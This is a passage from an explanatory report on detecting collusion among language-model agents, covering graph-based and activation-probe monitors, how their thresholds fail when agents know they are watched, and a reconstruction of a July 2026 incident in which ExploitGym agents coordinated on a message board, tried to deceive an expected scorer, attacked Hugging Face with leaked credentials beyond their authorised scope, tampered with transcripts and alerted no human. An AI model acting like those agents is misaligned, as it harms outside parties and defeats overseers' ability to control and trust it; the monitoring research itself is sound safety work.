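dispersion = outsiders that any member questions / all outsiders

By default, the false-consensus score is the average of loyalty and aggression, and the exclusion score is the average of loyalty and dispersion.

In an invented group of five agents, agents 1 and 2 support each other with strengths of 0.9 and 0.7. Each questions agent 3 with a strength of 0.9 and leaves agents 4 and 5 alone. The pair's loyalty is 1.6/2 = 0.8, its aggression is 1.8/6 = 0.3 and its dispersion is 1/3. It scores 0.55 for false consensus and 0.57 for exclusion.

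GroupGuard detects targeted suppression by looking for a victim, meaning an agent that receives unusually heavy questioning from only a few sources and sharply loses support. The published thresholds are puzzling. "Unusually heavy" means more than two standard deviations above the group's average, which is mathematically impossible in a group of five, the size used in the main tests. "Few sources" means an entropy below 0.6, which rules out even two equally active critics, whose entropy is at least 0.69. GroupGuard still detected suppression, so its code presumably differs from the published formulas, and anyone reusing it should check the code.

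Agents with high scores then receive test tasks, which are multiple-choice questions about conflicts at work. In one, a colleague questions the agent's schedule, and the possible responses range from thanking the colleague to rallying teammates for a public rebuttal. Each response has a score, with higher scores for more malicious ones. GroupGuard looks for the question q that best separates known attackers from known honest agents in simulations, by maximising

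f(q) = average score of malicious agents − average score of honest agents

With DeepSeek-V3.1, these tasks raised the accuracy of detecting false consensus from 63% to 83%. They would be less useful against agents that recognise a test and behave well in it.

In the main tests, two of the five agents colluded. Averaged over three models and all three patterns, accuracy was 80% for GroupGuard, 79% for G-Safeguard, and 68% for AutoDefense, which uses language models to analyse the text. If accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, labelling every agent honest would score 60%. GroupGuard's main advantage over G-Safeguard is that it needs no labelled training data. It also processed about 40% less text per question than AutoDefense, because it gives the test tasks only to suspects.

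These figures would be much worse if colluders were rare. For false consensus on general-knowledge questions, GroupGuard had a precision of 78% and a recall of 89%. Two in every five agents were colluders, implying that it flagged about 16% of the honest agents. Among 10,000 agents with 50 colluders, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce 44 true alarms and about 1,600 false ones, so fewer than 3% of alarms would be correct. The honest agents in this test shared a group with colluders, who may have provoked them into behaving suspiciously, so the false-alarm rate could be lower in ordinary groups.

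### Timing and missing messages

G-Safeguard and GroupGuard were both tested in groups that talk in rounds. G-Safeguard assumes that every agent acts once per round, after the agents that send it messages. Many real systems are asynchronous, meaning that each agent has its own queue of tasks and acts when its inputs are ready. In one hour, a programming agent might send 12 messages while a reviewer sends only one, about an outdated version of the code. A graph of that hour would mix new and old messages in a way that does not occur in the training data of a detector trained on regular rounds.

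*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of running a group, using the same roles, links and attacks for both. The table shows results for common-sense questions.

| Detector | Timing | Recall | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Rounds | 82% | 20% | 0.94 |
| G-Safeguard | Asynchronous | 55% | 45% | 0.71 |
| BlindGuard | Rounds | 63% | 30% | 0.82 |
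| BlindGuard | Asynchronous | 42% | 52% | 0.55 |

A detector that flags agents at random has a recall equal to its false-alarm rate. By that standard, G-Safeguard was only slightly better than chance in asynchronous groups at the thresholds used, and BlindGuard was worse. Results varied widely between runs, and Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, AcMAS, which uses models' internal activations. But both graph detectors got worse in all five of Xu and colleagues' tests, so the decline is probably real. Retraining the detectors on asynchronous runs might recover some of the loss.

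The links between agents can change too. *Monitoring LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (2025) points out that most graph-based defences assume a fixed network, and proposes one that continuously monitors messages and adjusts the links.

Graph methods cannot use messages they do not receive, and a graph of messages shows no link between agents that influence each other only through a shared file. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) suggests tamper-evident logs and permanent agent identifiers, which would help trace such influence. Yang and colleagues note that wider monitoring also raises privacy concerns and can concentrate sensitive information in one place. Even a complete record of messages may not be enough, because agents can coordinate harmfully without visible signs in their text.

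### Telling collusion from teamwork

Colluders support one another, talk in private and object to outsiders' proposals, but good colleagues do these things too. GroupGuard's formulas don't take into account who is right, so in the example with five agents, agents 1 and 2 would get the same scores if they were rightly correcting a mistake by agent 3. The only agent that knows a decisive fact may also look like an outlier, and removing it would harm the group.

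A fair test of a detector therefore needs honest groups that resemble colluding ones. Mohsin and Rahman's 1,900 honest episodes included:

- 600 in which agents coordinated in private for an honest reason
- 300 in which agents received the instructions to collude but refused
- 150 in which agents favoured the target and were free to say so
- 150 in which the chair openly favoured the target because of its cost

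The other 700 were ordinary discussions. A test that compares colluders only with honest agents from ordinary discussions can make a poor detector look good. A simple classifier that saw only message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size distinguished colluders from these agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC was only 0.54, close to chance, when the comparison was with agents that had refused to collude, probably because it had learned to recognise agents with extra instructions.

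Outcomes can also be ambiguous. Mohsin and Rahman ran a second test in which boards of agents reviewed flawed software changes, and honest boards sometimes approved them. The rule that flagged any vote for approval still had an AUROC of 0.98, but it caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Collusion is cooperation against the group's goal, so a pattern of mutual support isn't enough to prove it. An investigator can check whether the claims that a suspicious pair endorses are true. It may also help to replay the discussion with the evidence reversed, since honest agents should then switch sides, while colluders are likely to keep pushing the same option. If the pair has a private channel, the investigator can also run the comparison described earlier, with and without the channel. These checks take time, but an operator should make them before permanently removing an agent.

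### Choosing a detector

| Detector | What it needs | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Transcripts, ideally with written reasoning | High: a large model reads everything |
| G-Safeguard | All messages and links, regular rounds, labelled attacks | Low after training |
| BlindGuard | All messages and links, regular rounds | Low after training |
| GroupGuard | All messages | Medium: a model labels each message, and suspects take extra tests |
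| Confidence filter | Token probabilities | Very low |

For a small number of important decisions, a strong judge with access to everything is the simplest choice. It needs no training data, and it can give reasons for what it flags. In a large system, it makes sense to use a detector that takes little compute to select episodes for a judge.

Suppose the first detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of the company's 10,000 episodes, it passes on 45 malicious and 995 honest ones. If the judge then flags 80% of the malicious ones and 2% of the honest ones, people receive 36 true alarms and about 20 false ones. The judge has read only about a tenth of the episodes, and almost two-thirds of the alarms are correct. These invented figures assume that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may wrongly flag the same honest pair.

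The company has still missed 14 malicious episodes and doesn't know it. Reading a random sample of 200 episodes that raised no alarm would hardly help, since the sample would contain only 0.3 malicious ones on average. Planting 100 known attacks would measure recall to within about 9 percentage points, but only for the kinds of attack the tester has thought of.

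## Detecting collusion from the models' internal activations

A colluding agent's model has to process its secret instructions and work out its replies, so an operator with access to the model can inspect those computations for signs of collusion that a monitor reading only messages would miss. Detectors that do this have achieved nearly perfect scores. However, later tests by Mohsin and Rahman suggest that they mostly detect that somebody told an agent to collude, and are much worse at detecting whether the agent did so.

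### How an activation probe works

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token. People can't read these numbers directly, but a small classifier, called an activation probe, can learn which patterns go with which behaviour.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes to recognise colluders in five steps:

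1. Run groups in which some agents have secret instructions to collude and the others don't.
2. Record each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, in a layer near the middle of the model.
3. Rescale each number so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents.
5. Scale the list of weights to length 1, which gives a direction d.

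A new agent with rescaled activations z then gets the score

s = z · d = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

For example, if each token had only two numbers and d = (0.6, 0.8), an agent with z = (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A higher score means the agent's state looks more like a colluder's. More complicated classifiers did worse on new tasks. With Qwen3-32B, a small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.81 for logistic regression.

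Detecting collusion this way requires access to every agent's activations while it runs. A company that runs open-weight models on its own computers has this access, and so does a developer monitoring its own closed models. Outside evaluators have it if the developer grants it, but ordinary customers of a closed model don't. On an open network, where agents have many different owners, probably nobody could read the activations of all of them.

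Where a model's activations are accessible, probes take little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Xu and colleagues found that their own activation detector added 0.22% to the model's response time.

### From four scores to one verdict

A monitor must combine the agents' scores into one verdict to tell an operator whether anyone in the group is colluding. Rose and colleagues treat this as a choice between two hypotheses. Under H₀, nobody colludes. Under H₁, some group G of at least two agents colludes, but the monitor doesn't know which. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups, or 11 for four agents and 1,013 for ten.

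If only one group could possibly collude, the problem would have a known best solution. Let p_G(s) be the probability density of the observed scores if G colludes and p₀(s) their density if nobody does. The likelihood ratio is

Λ_G = p_G(s) / p₀(s)

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result from 1933, no test with the same false-alarm rate catches more collusion than one that raises an alarm when this ratio is high. When G is unknown, the monitor has to combine the ratios of all the possible groups, and there are two natural ways to do it:

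generalised likelihood ratio = the largest Λ_G

average likelihood ratio = Σ π(G) · Λ_G

Here π(G) is the weight of group G, and the weights add up to 1. A monitor without information about who might collude can give each of the 11 groups a weight of 1/11. The generalised ratio also uses the best-fitting value of any other unknown, such as how much collusion raises an agent's score.

The two can differ. In an invented example, honest agents' scores have a mean of 0 and colluders' scores have a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are independent, adding an agent with score s to a group multiplies the group's ratio by e^(2s − 2).

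| | Episode A | Episode B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the four agents | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 |
| Each agent's factor | 7.4, 7.4, 0.14, 0.14 | 2.2, 2.2, 2.2, 2.2 |
| Largest ratio | 54.6 (agents 1 and 2) | 24.5 (all four agents) |
| Average of the 11 ratios | 6.8 | 8.9 |

An operator with time to investigate only one episode would pick A if they went by the maximum and B if they went by the average. In A, most of the evidence points to one pair, and including ten less likely groups lowers the average. B has the higher average because all 11 of its groups have a ratio of about 5 or more.

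Neither method is better in general, because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how strongly this affects their scores, which the monitor doesn't know. Rose and colleagues give the example of agents that may collude in some rounds but not in others. The monitor should use each agent's highest score if collusion is rare but has a large effect on the scores, and add up the scores from every round if collusion is constant but has a small effect. A test designed for one case will do poorly in the other. Nobody has found a test that is best in all cases, and Rose and colleagues think there probably isn't one.

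The experiments mostly used simpler statistics. Peak Suspicion is the highest score in the group, which is equivalent to a generalised likelihood ratio test that assumes only one agent's score is raised. Deception Split is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest, which is equivalent to a generalised likelihood ratio test that assumes exactly two of the four agents collude. Deception Split is 0 in episode B, so it would miss a conspiracy of all four agents.

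### Coalitions of unknown size

To avoid assuming a number of colluders, Mohsin and Rahman adapted scan statistics, a method first developed to find unusual regions on a map. For every possible group C among n agents, they calculate

S(C) = (average score inside C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|))

where |C| is the number of agents in C. The denominator is there because an average of few scores varies more by chance. The group with the largest S becomes the suspected coalition.

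The best group of any given size consists of the top-scoring agents. With ten agents, the method therefore requires 9 calculations instead of 1,022. In episode A, S is 1.15 for the top agent alone, 2 for the top two and 1.15 for the top three, so the method identifies the right pair.

It detects nothing in episode B because it compares agents only with one another. Mohsin and Rahman's other scan statistic compares each agent with typical honest and colluding agents, then adds up the evidence from every agent that looks more like a colluder than an honest agent. This statistic would flag episode B, but it depends on a good estimate of how honest agents normally score.

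Evidence can also accumulate over time. Checking an ordinary test after every round gives false alarms more chances to occur. To avoid this, Rose and colleagues describe multiplying the likelihood ratios from successive rounds. If nobody colludes, the expected value of the product stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. An operator could therefore check after every round and stop the agents if the product reaches 100. The guarantee depends on knowing how honest agents' scores behave, and Rose and colleagues have not tested the method yet.

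### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test their framework, HELIOS. Its core is 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine, law and finance. In one, four agents decide which of two patients should get a liver transplant. Two of the agents have secret instructions to favour the patient preferred by the hospital's biggest financial donor, and they agree on their approach in a private channel. Each scenario also has a version in which all four agents are honest.

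The probes learned only from these committees. Rose and colleagues then tested them on two kinds of new task:

- six transfer tasks, in which agents sabotage code reviews or software releases, promote a stock, bias a knowledge base, or slant a research report or news story
- a blackjack game, in which one agent tracks the cards and covertly signals to its partner through small talk, using a code the pair invented for that game

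The table gives the AUROC of the best of five methods for each model.

| Model | Transfer tasks | Covert signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 |

(GPT-OSS-20B produced usable collusion in only three of the six transfer tasks.)

These scores somewhat overstate what an operator could achieve, because the best method differed from case to case and an operator would have to choose one beforehand. The 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B came from Activation Alignment, which measures how similar the agents' activations are. On the same games, Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. But on the transfer tasks with Qwen3-32B, Deception Split was the best method and Activation Alignment scored only 0.48. In groups of eight agents running on Qwen3-32B, no method exceeded 0.74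 on the transfer tasks, although all of them still detected collusion almost perfectly in blackjack.

Detecting collusion at a low false-alarm rate is harder. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of collusion in the transfer tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman reran the benchmark on its released activations and got 17 to 23%, depending on the model. They also point out that the benchmark has too few honest runs to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. The transfer tasks have only 36, so "1%" means no false alarms among them, and the true rate could still be as high as about 8%.

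Language models that read the blackjack conversations did worse than the probes unless they were given examples of the kind of collusion being tested. A Qwen judge caught 1 of 20 colluding pairs. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not. Given examples of collusion in committees, which the probes had been trained on, it caught 11 of 20 colluding pairs with no false alarms. Given examples of covert signalling at blackjack, it classified every game correctly. The probes' advantage is therefore that they detected a form of collusion they had not been trained on.

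### Collusion without instructions

The probes transferred less well to collusion that nobody had requested. Rose and colleagues recreated Shi and colleagues' game, in which two agents approve each other's work without being able to check it. At least one agent accepted in 229 of 480 rounds. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, the second best had 0.64, and the other three were close to chance.

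Accepting unchecked work isn't proof of collusion, though, and the agents' justifications and later reflections showed signs of it in only 2 of the 229 rounds. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their own probe to the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, it performed at chance (0.50), while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89. The agents in those episodes had colluded openly in their messages. Uninstructed collusion isn't always hidden, so it is worth reading the messages as well when looking for it.

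Rose and colleagues also tried a simulation inspired by the Hugging Face attack, in which agents could share solutions on a message board. In 1,152 runs, only four agents did so. The best AUROC was 0.74, but this result is almost uninformative because there were so few positive cases and the probe came from a different model. The researchers had to cut the probe's list of 5,120 numbers to 2,880 to make it fit.

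### Detecting departures from normal

AcMAS, which Xu and colleagues published in July 2026, needs no examples of bad behaviour to learn what a bad agent looks like. It averages the activations of about 100 normal responses, after scaling each to length 1, and measures how far an agent has moved from this average μ:

δ = 1 − cosine similarity between the agent's activations and μ

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction. AcMAS flags an agent if δ exceeds 0.12, so it would flag a similarity of 0.80 but not 0.95. Xu and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose this threshold.

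They compared AcMAS with the two graph detectors described earlier. The table shows each detector's range of F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) across five tests.

| Detector | Agents act in rounds | Agents act asynchronously |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 |

AcMAS hardly suffers when agents act asynchronously, because it examines each agent separately and ignores the order of messages. (The paper's abstract puts the graph methods at 0.38 in that condition, but G-Safeguard did better than that in every test.)

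The attacks were misleading prompts, manipulated tool results and false memories, so these tests did not measure how well AcMAS detects collusion. AcMAS also raised false alarms on 4 to 7% of honest agents, so most of its alarms would be false if attackers were rare.

A change of task can also cause false alarms. When Xu and colleagues moved AcMAS from common-sense questions to tasks with tools, it flagged every honest agent. Adding 200 normal examples from the new tasks to the 100 old ones cut the false-alarm rate to 16%, and adding 300 cut it to 7%. An operator who knows the task has changed can instead discard the old average and compute a new one from 50 to 100 examples.

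### Controlling for the outcome and the instruction

In November 2026, Mohsin and Rahman identified a weakness in the tests of both detectors. Every malicious agent had received a bad instruction or misleading input, and no honest agent had. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the instruction or input, whatever the agent then did.

As precautions, Rose and colleagues varied names and styles, gave some honest agents a forceful manner, and used an identical final request for all four agents. They also tried to train a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But the colluders' secret instructions were still in the model's context when it computed its activations. That test can't reveal whether the main probe relies on those instructions, because none of the honest agents had them. The same problem affects the blackjack results,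 because even if the small talk looks innocent, only the colluders' prompts contained instructions to signal in secret.

Mohsin and Rahman added three controls.

**A fair test uses activations from before the vote and counts every attempt.** As the previous section described, a rule based only on the votes can detect successful collusion almost perfectly. For the NARCBench committees, Rose and colleagues describe taking activations from the discussion before the vote, which avoids part of this problem. However, they kept only the 36 of 50 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as planned and visibly coordinated. Mohsin and Rahman also counted failed attempts, and on their committees the NARCBench probe caught 7% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Retraining the probe on these committees with the same method made no difference (6%).

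**Tests should include agents that received the instruction and refused.** In 300 episodes, some agents got the same instructions and invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying they had decided not to take part. The retrained NARCBench probe could not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). AcMAS did little better. Its code isn't public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detector from its description. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of agents that had coordinated in private for an honest reason, and 19% of ordinary honest agents.

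One remedy is to train the probe on refusers and other innocent look-alikes as well. This probe caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But a refuser's prompt contains a note that a colluder's doesn't, so the probe may have learned only to detect the note. When Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instructions and private messages and recomputed the activations from the same public replies, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In repeat tests with code reviews and two other models, it fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

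This probe also flagged 59% of the cases in which colluders had received instructions but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% of the cases in which they did act. The result depends partly on what colluders do, but the probe is still likely to flag a colluder that takes no action.

**Evaluations should measure how much collusion can be detected from the public conversation alone.** Probes beat text monitors by a wide margin in these tests, but much of their advantage comes from access to instructions that the public conversation doesn't contain. Even a detector that knew every agent's public position caught only 5% of attempts. In the attempts where no colluder argued for the target in public, it caught none, while the probe caught 77%. The text monitors' low scores therefore don't necessarily mean that they are poor monitors. An operator who can read the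 agents' prompts could look for the instructions there.

A detector of secret instructions is still useful when the operator can't see the instructions, for example because an attacker hid them in a document. Flagging an agent that refused them would then reveal a real attack. Removing that agent would be a mistake, though, because it did what the operator would have wanted.

### What survives the controls

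Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations contain any trace of an agent's decision whether to collude. They gave agents the collusion instructions, told them that joining was optional, and trained a probe to separate 674 agents that clearly joined from 560 that refused. All of these agents had the same prompt, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the instructions.

On new scenarios, this decision probe separated joiners from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated the original colluders from the original refusers, with an AUROC of 0.93 when the instructions were in place and 0.73 without them. The second score is much lower, but it is still well above chance and the other probe's 0.61, so the activations do seem to contain some trace of the decision.

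The signal is too faint for a good alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the decision probe at first caught 19% of attempts. Adding more kinds of honest agents to its training data raised this to 45%. Its worst mistakes involved honest agents that had agreed on something in private. Adding more examples of joiners didn't help, so Mohsin and Rahman think the signal itself limits detection, at least in models of this size.

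They also tested agents with a collusive goal but no instructions to collude. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on the replies of agents that had colluded, after deleting the instructions from the context. They trained a second adapter on the replies of agents that had coordinated honestly. In a pilot on ten new scenarios, all agents received the same honest prompt. Agents with the collusive adapter voted for the target 96% of the time, while those with the honest adapter never did.

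The probe trained with refusers distinguished these agents from those with the honest adapter at an AUROC of 0.995, although its training data included no agents with a trained-in goal. It did almost as well (0.991) on messages written before anyone in the coalition had publicly argued for the target. Text classifiers scored 0.76 to 0.81. This is good evidence that probes can detect more than the words of an instruction.

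But a probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. At the threshold set to give 1% false alarms in the earlier tests, this probe flagged every colluding run, but also 21% of the runs with the honest adapter and 28% of those with no adapter. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

To test whether the probe's direction plays a causal role in collusion, Mohsin and Rahman erased it from colluders' activations as the colluders wrote. Successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%, compared with 43% when a random direction was erased. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The direction seems to contribute to collusion, but it is not enough to cause it alone.

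### What the comparisons cannot separate

A probe learns whatever differs between the two groups in its training data. Mohsin and Rahman list these differences for each comparison, except for the resulting differences in what the agents write.

| Comparison | Differences between the groups |
|---|---|
| Colluders and ordinary honest agents | Instruction, goal, decision |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal, decision |
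| Joiners and refusers with the same prompt | Decision |
| Agents with collusive and honest adapters | Weights, goal, decision |

Only the comparison under the same prompt isolates the decision to join in principle, and even there nobody assigned that decision at random. Agents may have joined more often when a case offered a better excuse, and the probe could be detecting the excuse. Deleting the instructions gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which may explain some of the fall to 0.61. The colluders' replies may have left traces of their style in the adapters' weights, and a probe could respond to those traces instead of a goal.

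Mohsin and Rahman think the probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent hasn't refused, wherever the goal came from. That would explain why the probes also flag agents that hold the goal but don't act on it. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this interpretation directly. All their colluding agents were instructed or trained to collude, so the results don't show whether probes can detect agents that come up with the idea themselves.

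The same doubt applies to identifying the colluders. Before the vote, the first scan statistic identified the exact coalition in nearly every case without knowing its size. But the agents that stood out were those that had received the instructions, so the method may have been detecting who received them rather than who colluded. If so, it would work less well in a group where every agent received the invitation and only some accepted.

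### Thresholds that stop working

An operator sets the threshold using episodes known to be honest. With 199 of them and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, a standard method uses the second-highest score as the threshold, because a new honest episode has a 2 in 200 chance of exceeding it. This guarantee holds only if new honest episodes resemble the old ones.

In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, new wordings of the instructions raised the probe's scores for honest agents, so the guarantee on the false-alarm rate no longer held. Setting the threshold using a wording that the probe hadn't seen in training brought the rate back to 1.0%. Moving a probe and its threshold between the committees and code reviews raised the rate from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other, even though the AUROC stayed above 0.96.

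Scores can fall when agents know about the monitor. Warning agents that their internal states were being read cut the share of attempts caught from 87% to 71%, and telling the colluders to evade the monitor cut it to 55%. Most of this loss came from a general fall in scores, including those of honest agents, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. In a similar test, Rose and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, and Deception Split's AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.82. Neither study trained agents to defeat the probe, which would be a much harder test.

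### A checklist for judging a monitor

Mohsin and Rahman turned their controls into a protocol for testing collusion monitors. The list below draws on that protocol and on the other problems in this section. Most of its questions also apply to monitors that read text.

1. Can the operator get activations from every agent in the real system, including agents that belong to someone else?
2. Did the testers score episodes before the outcome was known, and did they count failed attempts?
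3. Did the honest groups include agents that had received the bad instruction and refused it, and agents that had talked in private for a good reason?
4. How much of the AUROC is left after deleting the instruction from the context?
5. Can the monitor separate agents that had the same prompt but made different choices?
6. How well does a classifier do if it sees only message lengths and speaking order? How well does the best available reader of the conversation do?
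7. Has anyone tried the monitor on agents whose goal came from training, and on collusion that nobody instructed?
8. What share of attempts does it catch at a 1% false-alarm rate, and were there enough honest episodes to measure that? At 0.1%, even 3,894 honest episodes allow only about four false alarms.
9. Did the testers choose the method for combining agents' scores before they saw the results, and does it work for coalitions of different sizes?
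10. Does the threshold still hold for new tasks, new wordings and agents that know about the monitor? If not, how many honest episodes does it take to reset it?

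## Reconstructing a real incident: the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on small groups of agents to which they had given secret instructions. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody knew at first which of tens of thousands of agents had taken part, what they had agreed to do, or why. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out. They published their findings on August 26, 2026, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

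### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve secret data, called a flag. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

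Many of the tasks were impossible by accident, because the flaw offered no way to reach the flag. Late on July 8, an agent concluded that its own task was impossible and left a message in the repository asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, this message board had about 1,200 users and over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected.

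The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them. By the afternoon of July 11, hundreds of agents had joined in, and about 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack. About 700 agents took part in all. They gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

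Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on July 20.

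### How the group organised itself

Ten hours after the first message, the board was joined by an agent with the same task as its founder but a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes to this agent, PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the end of the name), which became the main coordinator. It split the search for a general way to cheat into several projects and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

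The coordinator never controlled the whole group. METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 but only 5% by July 11. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping the coordinator would probably not have prevented the attack.

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. They claimed ownership of files, asked others to hold off and vetoed one another's plans. When the owner of one shared file went silent and the file vanished, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and then restored the file from a backup. The owner later thanked the teammate. Other agents followed the rules only in form. For example, one proposed a riskier step and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes.

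After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the first agent had no chance of a passing score anyway and that the results would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent decided that fairness required it to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it did. In another experiment, a volunteer ran a test that might crash it permanently and never reported back. Within minutes, other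 agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Such sacrifices gave the group information that a lone agent could not get. An agent stops running soon after it submits its answer, so it never learns how the scoring works, but its peers can learn something from its submission. METR noticed no agents that used others' work without contributing anything. Even so, the group never found a general way past the scorer during the period under investigation, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination was helpful rather than distracting.

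### Why the agents joined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. This figure is a poor guide to what a typical agent would do, because the agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and most of them had found the board while looking for a way to cheat.

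METR had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
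| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another admitted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the scope of its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed.

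No agent alerted a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. These agents decided that reporting was not their job, saw no easy way to do it, or posted on the message board instead. We can't tell how many agents would have reported to a human if they had had an obvious channel for it.

### The investigation, step by step

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

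1. Which models took part, and were any of them meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw. To answer the remaining questions, METR had to reconstruct what the agents had written and done.

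METR started with a copy of the message board, which contained 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and METR pieced them together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The copy leaves out what agents sent through other channels, which METR believes was a small share. OpenAI made the copy on July 20, a week after agents gained administrator access to the system that stored the board. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter the messages, because it saw no successful deletions and little reason for agents to attempt any.

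For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 of the agents' transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check whether any were missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR could find the agents behind only three. (OpenAI later found six.) OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, some of which METR already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR identified the likely author of 99.

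This check is one of the best parts of the investigation, because without it METR would have based its conclusions on less than a third of the relevant activity. But it covers only the main board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using that board might appear in neither the messages nor the transcripts. Many transcripts are also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents tampered with their transcripts.

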